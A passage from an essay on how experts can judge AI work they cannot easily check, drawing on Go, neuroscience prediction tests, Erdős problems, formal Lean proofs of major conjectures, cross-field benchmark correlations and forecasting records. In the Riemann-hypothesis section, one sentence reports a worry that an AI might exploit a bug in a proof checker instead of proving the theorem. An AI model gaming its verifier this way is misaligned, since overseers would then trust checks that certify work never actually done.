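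Time probably matters too, although none of these trials compared short and long deadlines. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes to read each case, reach a diagnosis and decide whether to check the AI's advice. More time is not always enough, since the NASA scientists neglected the references even in two-hour sessions.

The harder an answer is to verify, the more likely people are to defer to it, according to the same review of medical education. Hicks describes how this difficulty varies in law. A free online tool can show whether a cited case exists. Checking whether it supports the argument means reading it, and checking whether a later court has overturned it usually requires a paid service. Even if every citation in an AI-written brief is correct, the brief may concede a point that the client could have won, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely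 to notice.

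## When the work is too hard to judge by reading it

A lawyer who spots a needless concession in an AI-written brief understands the case better than the AI does. The heuristic assumes that the expert has this advantage. But if a model can do a task better than the expert, the expert may be unable to tell whether an answer that departs from normal practice is a mistake or an improvement.

### A move that looked like a mistake

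In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, against Lee's stones on the fourth. According to *Move 37*, a web page about the game, traditional theory treated such a stone as too far from the edge to claim territory and too close to it to influence the centre. Michael Redmond, a commentator who held the top professional rank, said, "I thought it was a mistake." Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, said he had never seen a human play it. Lee took 15 minutes to reply, and commentators who were shocked at first later called the move "beautiful" and "creative", according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017).

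Go professionals meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition, because the game is regular and they get plenty of feedback. But they had learned from games between people, where strong players rarely made such a move.

A commenter in the online discussion *What was so great about move 37* objects that people credited AlphaGo with creativity only because it had won. The objection has some merit, because a player can win despite a bad move. Testing move 37 by itself would mean playing many games from the same position, with and without it. AlphaGo's 4–1 victory is evidence that it was stronger than Lee, which is a reason to distrust a first impression of its odd moves, but it doesn't show that any particular one was good.

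AlphaGo's one defeat illustrates this. In the fourth game Lee's move 78 impressed the commentators, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, said the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent at that point, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87 (quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond went through the game again the next day and concluded that Lee's move did not actually work, although it had somehow led AlphaGo into error.

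The program's estimate was sometimes better than the commentary. Late in the first game, Redmond still called it "very close", while Hassabis, whose team could see AlphaGo's estimate, was sure the program was winning, according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. Lee then resigned. But the fourth game shows that nobody could simply trust the program's estimate instead of the expert's. Even after the match, Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) says only that an early move in the fifth game looked like a mistake and "could have been a creative and effective new move".

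### Betting on experiments

Scientists can compare their judgement with a model's by having both predict the results of experiments that have already been done. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) did this with a test called BrainBench, described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts from recent articles in the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each that was coherent but reported a different result. For each of 200 abstracts, 171 neuroscientists and a set of language models had to pick the real version. The neuroscientists averaged 63.4 per cent and the models 81.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Counting only the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise raised the human score to 66.2 per cent.

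These figures show what happens when a weaker judge marks a stronger one. Because each question has two options, whenever the expert and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. If *m* is the model's accuracy, *e* is the expert's, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

share of disagreements in which the model is right = m(1 − e) / [m(1 − e) + e(1 − m)]

With BrainBench's averages, the expert and the model would disagree on about 42 questions in 100. The model would be right on 30 of these and the expert on 12, so an expert who counted every disagreement as the model's error would be mistaken in 72 per cent of them. This share exceeds half whenever the model is more accurate than the expert, but the expert can't tell just from disagreeing with the model that it is more accurate.

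The assumption that mistakes are unrelated is only approximately true, but Luo and colleagues found that the questions that were hard for people were mostly not the ones that were hard for models (a correlation of 0.15). Different models were much more alike in which questions were hard for them (0.75).

An expert who disagreed with a model could not have settled the matter by reading its argument either, because the models gave none. The researchers counted the version with lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, as the model's choice. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text running backwards also did well on BrainBench, so the patterns these models use do not depend on reading a paper in the order a scientist would.

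BrainBench is now mainly of historical interest, and later tests have been less favourable to models. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models of the time, without special training, did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers the natural sciences and uses a harder format, models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time and specialists about 20 per cent. The specialists were much better than the models at knowing which of their own predictions to trust. Where that is true, an objection the expert feels sure of deserves more weight than the formula gives it, because the formula uses only average accuracy.

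### Ten problems that had already been solved

A correct argument settles a question in mathematics, unlike in neuroscience, but the person announcing the result may still misdescribe it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, because GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. According to The Decoder, "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

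Few people were as well placed as Bloom to see what was wrong with the announcement, but the error he corrected was the claim that the solutions were new, not a flaw in the mathematics. A reader could have checked every line of the ten solutions without discovering that they were old. Bloom himself had not known about them, so GPT-5 had been useful for searching the literature.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". For a while, events seemed to support this view. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to solve Erdős Problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems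 Are Falling to AI* (2026). By 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. The same month a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini to go through 700 problems marked as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine leading mathematicians studied the proof and confirmed it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

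Expert reading worked well in that case, but it took a lot of the experts' attention, which is scarce. Quanta Magazine quotes Bloom as saying that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human has read" and no human is going to read. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from models, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who will check them.

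### A counterexample anyone can check

Some results are very hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, was about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The slopes of such a map at any point determine a number called the Jacobian determinant. If it isn't zero, different inputs near that point give different outputs, so the map is reversible there. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map must be reversible, so no two inputs can give the same output. With one variable this is obvious, since a graph with a constant non-zero slope is a slanted straight line.

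On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the announcement. The counterexample takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns three others:

1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

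Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) sets out two things to check. The map's Jacobian determinant must be a non-zero constant, and it is −2 everywhere. At least two inputs must also give the same output, and three do: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0).

Anyone comfortable with fractions can check the shared output. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The three outputs are then:

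1. (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
2. −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
3. 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes more algebra, but a computer can calculate it with a few lines of code, such as those in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently verified the map in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but it remains open in two.

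Doctorow could not tell whether Tao's conversation with ChatGPT about this counterexample was any good, and most readers couldn't either. But whatever they think of AI, they can check the counterexample itself without following the conversation.

Checking the map doesn't explain how anyone could have found it. Tao points out that the determinant could have contained more than a thousand terms besides the constant, all of which cancel out, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. He also explains why three inputs share the same output. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear factors, so it can be written in three ways as a linear factor times a quadratic, and each way corresponds to a different input. Tao still found no completely satisfying geometric reason for one step in the construction.

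A day or two after the announcement, the mathematician John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Cook reports in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) that Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open. An expert who saw only that exchange would have seen Claude make an obvious error about mathematics in the same week that a Claude model helped settle one of the best-known problems in the field. One would expect this reply from a model relying on training data from before the discovery.

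### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, describing solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). No small group of experts could read so much new research quickly. Nobody could have read it all by the next day, so the three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors the other 719 manuscripts contain.

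About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An ordinary published proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, whereas a formal proof must include every step. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

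Until recently, writing formal proofs was so laborious that few mathematicians did it. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but a manuscript with code can still be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems released with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A reader who trusts a paper because it "comes with Lean code", without checking what the code proves,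 is making much the same mistake as someone who trusts a chatbot's answer because it has a citation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a known estimate. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge had guided the approach, but wrote in the announcement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the one Riemann studied.

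The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge said that a paper would have been a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'", according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He put its length at about 60,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person would need 10,000 hours to read it, or about five years of full-time work.

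Mathematicians confirmed the proof in a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct because it met four conditions:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
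3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several programs, written by different people in different languages, checked every step.

The last condition needs several programs because a proof checker can have bugs, and different programs are unlikely to share one. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that people found a number of bugs in Lean and other checkers in 2026, as AI became good at looking for them. Some worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. Two checkers used on the Riemann proof, one of them written by Breitner, have themselves been formally proved, relative to standard set theory, never to accept a false proof.

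Five days later, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It too passed every check, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but almost nobody yet understands why it is true. Rubinstein is using AI to help write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from 13 other statements, none of which it fully proves. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

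An expert who judged the proof by reading a few hundred lines would have found it bloated and obscure, and Alpöge agrees that most of it is probably unnecessary. Although these faults would suggest confusion in a student's work, here they were not evidence of whether the proof was correct.

### What the checker leaves to experts

A formal check settles whether the stated theorem follows from the axioms, the system's basic assumptions. It doesn't depend on anyone's reputation or taste, or on who or what wrote the proof. But it can't settle whether the statement means what its author intended.

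Xena gives the example of someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that says "natural numbers" without excluding zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a properly formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A wrongly worded statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it would pass every check.

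A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the missing condition at once, but other statements are much harder to read. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. To confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because experts had agreed on the statement before the proof existed. They had to understand that statement but not the 17 million lines that prove it.

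A proof checker also can't verify that a result is new, as Bloom's correction showed, or that a paper credits earlier work properly. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports complaints made in August about the academic standards of OpenAI's papers, a dispute that even a flawless formal proof would not settle. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

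Experts must also decide whether a true, new result matters. Gowers's opinion of the unit distance proof was partly about its importance, which Lean can't check. Landymore reports that many mathematicians doubt the value of proofs they can't learn from. They may be right, but this doesn't make the theorems any less true.

Some specialists think more highly of AI after seeing what it can do. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven experts in formal proof, says that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems", but warns that rushing to formalise mathematics badly could do lasting damage. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because there was no point once AI could. Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, considers current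 models clearly better at mathematics than he is, though he says the proofs he writes up afterwards are simpler and easier to read than theirs.

### Fields without a proof checker

Few fields have anything like the proof checker Lean. Suppose a model argues that a medieval charter long accepted as genuine is a forgery. A historian can look up the manuscripts it cites, test its claims about the handwriting, and reject the argument if the sources don't exist. If those details hold up, the historian still has to weigh them against everything else known about the period, and no program can certify the conclusion. The model may have noticed a pattern that specialists had missed, or it may have built a plausible case from coincidences, and a specialist might not be able to tell which.

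In business or military strategy, the result is eventually known, but it may be weak evidence of whether the advice was good. If a company follows a model's advice to leave its most profitable market and profits fall, they might have fallen further had it stayed. Luck can also make good advice fail or bad advice succeed. A Go program can play thousands of games, which averages out the luck, but a company makes such a decision once.

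Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz). If he is right, models may improve fastest in the fields where experts least need to rely on their impressions. A historian or strategist could then be working with a model that is superb at mathematics, but have no direct evidence of how good it is at history or strategy.

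Part of the work in these fields can still be turned into testable predictions. Before an archive opens, the historian and the model could each write down what they expect the papers to show, and someone else could score both afterwards, much as Luo and colleagues did with neuroscientists. A strategist could do the same with forecasts of competitors' prices over the next year. One correct prediction would prove little, but the scores from a hundred would start to show whose judgement to trust when the two disagree. The scores would still not show whether the historian or the model had better explained why a war began.

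## Carrying a verdict to other fields and later models

A historian whose chatbot is superb at mathematics may hope that it is equally good at history. Sceptics infer from a model's poor answers in one field that it will answer poorly in others. Both inferences depend on how closely a model's quality in one field correlates with its quality in another.

### A philosophy teacher and a newspaper

The essay *Gell-Mann checks* begins with a philosophy teacher whose lessons seemed sensible until the subject turned to nuclear power, which the teacher plainly did not understand. That probably shouldn't cast much doubt on the philosophy, since a philosophy teacher doesn't claim to know about reactors. A newspaper, however, claims to cover nuclear power as rigorously as politics, so a bad article about one counts against its coverage of the other. Mistakes count for less when the subject is unusually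 hard for outsiders, so the essay treats a newspaper's mistakes about AI as weaker evidence than mistakes about economics would be.

The teacher's error is still some evidence about their reliability in other subjects. Someone who lectures on reactors without noticing their own confusion may also press on through a passage of Hegel they haven't understood. The habit of ignoring confusion may carry over even though the two subjects require different knowledge.

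Language models can be divided in a similar way. The same program answers questions in every field and tends to answer even when it should decline, but the amount and quality of the text it learned from vary widely from field to field. An expert who finds a fault can therefore ask which kind it is. A chatbot that invents a reference in aeroacoustics may well invent one in tax law too. Misreading a rare abbreviation, as the NASA scientists' system did with "BVI", is much weaker evidence about subjects with plenty of text and few rare abbreviations.

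### How far a low score carries

Statistics gives a way to say how much a result in one field should change expectations in another. Imagine grading many models out of 100 in two fields, with the same average and the same spread of scores in each. Let *r* be the correlation between the fields, which is 1 if a model's score in one field fixes its score in the other and 0 if there is no linear link between them. The best simple prediction is then:

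expected score elsewhere = average + r × (observed score − average)

Suppose the average score is 80 and an expert finds that a model scores 60 in the expert's own field. If *r* is 0.7, the expected score in the other field is 80 + 0.7 × (60 − 80), or 66. If *r* is 0.2, it is 76. Under Crichton's courtroom maxim, the expert would expect 60 in the other field too, which is right only if *r* is 1. The same formula applies to good results, so with an *r* of 0.7, a score of 100 in one field predicts 94 in the other.

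Fields also differ in difficulty. In that case the formula needs two averages:

expected score elsewhere = average elsewhere + r × (observed score − average here)

If every current model scores about 60 on tax questions, a 60 from one of them is average and no reason to expect less of that model in geography. A tax accountant who has tried only one chatbot can't tell whether its 60 reflects the chatbot or the subject.

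Small samples weaken the inference further. Suppose models' true scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, and the expert asked only ten questions, so that luck alone would move the observed score by about 13 points. With an *r* of 0.7, the best estimate for the other field rises from 66 to about 75, because much of the apparent shortfall may be bad luck. With 100 questions, it would be about 68.

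### Evidence that abilities go together

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how well a single number per model could account for its scores on many of them. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this equation:

score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

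Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, which means that the equation accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. On those with more than 40, it was 0.81. The researchers had fitted the equation to the same scores, which makes the fit look better than it would on new ones, but a single capability number per model still explained much of the variation.

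Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published a figure closer to *r*. It compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. Rank correlation isn't quite the *r* in the formula, but using 0.68 as a rough guide, the expert's 60 would become an expected 66 elsewhere.

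That is probably too high for someone judging current models, because differences in release date raise the correlation. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, and one of the tests in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. A correlation that depends partly on GPT-2 being bad at everything is a poor guide to whether one of today's chatbots is worse than its rivals in several fields at once. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

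Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two causes that could produce a high correlation between scores on different tasks, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". If the cause is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. If the cause is contingent, each skill takes separate work, but the scores rise together because customers want many skills and developers work on all of them. A failure in tax law would be real evidence about medicine if the cause is deep, but would mainly show that the developer had not yet put enough work into tax law if the cause is contingent.

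The essay finds some evidence for the contingent view. The strongest common factor, which correlated positively with all the main benchmarks, accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker factor separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at the computer-task end, which matched the company's known emphasis on coding. Ho and colleagues saw a similar split. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. These patterns come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the essay's writer doesn't consider the second factor very strong evidence for the contingent view.

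### Evidence that they come apart

Benchmarks in mathematics and coding have a lot in common, including answers that a program can mark. Comparisons of factual knowledge cover a wider range of professions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to 36 models, without web search. The topics fell into six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a group comprising science, engineering and mathematics. The instructions said that it was better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly, and the scoring reflected this:

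net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but 7th in science. Its rankings were uneven, but a model ranked 16th overall was still far more likely to place 7th in some field than last in it. Jackson and colleagues compared models with one another within each field, so their rankings show which model is strongest in law but not whether models in general are stronger in law than in medicine.

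The sharper split was between general ability and reliability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a combined index of other benchmarks but badly here, because they answered so many questions wrongly instead of declining. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with weaker general scores, did well here. In the transfer step, *r* therefore depends on what the expert has measured. A chatbot's skill at solving problems in one field may predict its skill in another but be little help in predicting how often it will make up a fact.

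Part of the unevenness comes from the training text. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) cite 2023 research to warn that tests of well-known facts can hide how often models make things up where data are sparse. They recommend asking about obscure subjects, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Experts deal with many such obscure facts in their work. A specialist in a minor tax treaty is therefore likely to see more errors than someone asking about income tax, and the specialist's experience transfers best to other obscure subjects.

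Training also favours fields where a program can mark the answers, because developers can let a model practise there without paying people to judge each attempt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that even within mathematics, progress has been faster on the parts that are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples, than on inventing theories. The quality of a model's proofs is therefore weak evidence of how well it would edit a novel, and vice versa.

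Nobody has measured a single *r* that suits every pair of fields. A value near 0.7 is defensible for two exam-like subjects if the comparison includes old models. A lower value is safer for current models or for fields as different as algebra and literary style. Experts can generalise from their own field to others more reliably about a model's invented facts and references than about its skill.

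### The failures people hear about

In the cases so far, the expert has reported an ordinary result. But people are more likely to post a chatbot's absurd answers than its adequate ones, which changes what a reader can infer from a post.

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly in every field, and 1,000 experts each ask it ten questions. By chance, about 33 of them will see it get at least half wrong. If only those 33 write about it, readers will find dozens of truthful expert reports of a model that fails at least half the time, although its real failure rate is 20 per cent in every field.

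Readers can correct for this if they know how many people tried and how many questions those people asked, but they seldom know. A smaller sample chosen in advance also works. If a reader asks three friends in different professions to test a chatbot and report whatever happens, their reports are better evidence than the 33 posts.

Tests have a similar bias. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention. Designers also make benchmarks hard, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough, so a low score doesn't measure how often those models are wrong in daily use. Publicity for successes is also selective. Google released Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which it was the best model.

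### An argument from many fields

A stronger argument for the heuristic needs no estimate of *r*. Breunig heard the same complaint from people in one trade after another, always about AI in their own line of work. If a model has disappointed experts in every field anyone has looked at, we can reasonably expect it to disappoint experts in the next one.

This is an ordinary induction, and it can be strong. If someone chose 20 fields at random and an expert in each found the model poor, we could be 95 per cent confident that it was poor in at least 86 per cent of all fields. The argument also accounts for the main evidence against it, which is that people think well of the model outside their own fields, because they can't see its errors there.

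In practice, neither the fields nor the experts who speak up are a random sample. A more serious problem is that experts in different fields may share a demanding standard. They tend to ask harder questions than ordinary users do, and to compare the answers with their own best work. Suppose a well-read journalist gives competent answers on any subject. Specialists in all 20 fields would still find mistakes and omissions, and might truthfully report that the journalist was out of their depth. Their reports would sound much the same if the journalist were poor in every field, so the reports can't be used to tell a good generalist from a poor one.

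A fixed standard applied across many fields can show whether a verdict from one field holds in others. OpenAI's GDPval test applied such a standard to 44 occupations, with an ordinary professional as the baseline. GPT-4o, which was in wide use when Breunig wrote in April 2025, matched or beat the professional only 12.5 per cent of the time. By that standard, the people who complained to Breunig were probably right about the chatbots most of them were using, and anyone who generalised from their complaints to other professions would usually have been right too. A year later, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional 84.9 per cent of the time. Experts could still have made the same complaints by their own standards, but the complaints no longer supported the same conclusion about work of this kind.

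If specialists in every field find faults that others miss, a lay reader should still expect an answer on an unfamiliar subject to contain faults. This holds even if specialists are strict, because the prediction is only about what they would notice. It doesn't imply that the lay reader could get a better answer elsewhere.

People who work with AI every day still disagree about how much of their work it can do. After Patel predicted rapid progress, a reader called Jim asked whether Patel had "a real job where you use this stuff", because Jim did and was seeing no such progress. Patel (2026) conceded most of the point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replying that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor". This can be reconciled with GDPval because GDPval's tasks come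 with full instructions and all the files, while a video editor has to learn over months what a particular client likes. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. Patel and Jim disagree about how long this will last.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The heuristic's last step, persistence, is a forecast, because saying that a model's failing will still be there in a year predicts no progress on it. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more formal forecasts and found that most had been too cautious. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest behind, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic,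 and only slightly. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was best to expect it in six to 18 months.

But Epoch AI found that in another exercise, on progress during 2025, the median forecast was right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench. The table shows some results from both exercises.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
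|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | 40% (median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), end of 2025 | 60% (median) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |

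The accurate forecasts do not support the assumption that models' failings persist. Models scored 24.5 per cent on OSWorld at the start of that exercise, so the forecasters who expected 60 per cent were already predicting that many of the failures would disappear within about a year, and their forecast was still too low.

Experts in AI were also badly wrong about mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, partly in the belief that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than having new ideas.

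Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. The criticism that AI hasn't changed most people's working lives can therefore stay true long after models pass the tests critics once relied on.

### A verdict that held for a year and then failed

Forecasting world events is a field with experts, clear results and repeated tests. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecasting specialist, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) called that "probably true at the time" but thought the best models and the best people were now close. De Neufville has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters, and so has a stake in the new verdict.

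Results from a series of contests support the change of mind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of AI bots with professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A score of 0 means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Contest | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
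| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Earlier false promises are a reason to ask for evidence about a new model, but they aren't evidence about how it performs. By the middle of 2025, the professionals had won four contests in a row against the bots, which did worst in the latest one. James Bennett's argument about repeated false promises would have seemed to apply then, but by the following spring the gap had almost gone.

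The summer difference between the bot team and the professionals was far too small to be statistically significant, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The result also depends on using only the ten best bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Someone who tried an ordinary bot could still fairly report that it was much worse than a professional.

Good results may not transfer either. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how far that success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional ones that ask how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. A sceptic who wants a test before generalising from a model's successes should also want one before generalising from its failures.

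### Criticisms that dated and criticisms that lasted

Criticisms have dated fastest when they named a specific task whose answers a program could check. Patel lists a series of such criticisms about mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from school competitions. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open Erdős problems, but perhaps only neglected ones, and by the autumn they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. De Neufville recalls forecasting bots that failed to make probabilities add up to 100 per cent, and models that could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". These criticisms were fair when people made them, but they also gave developers specific problems to fix.

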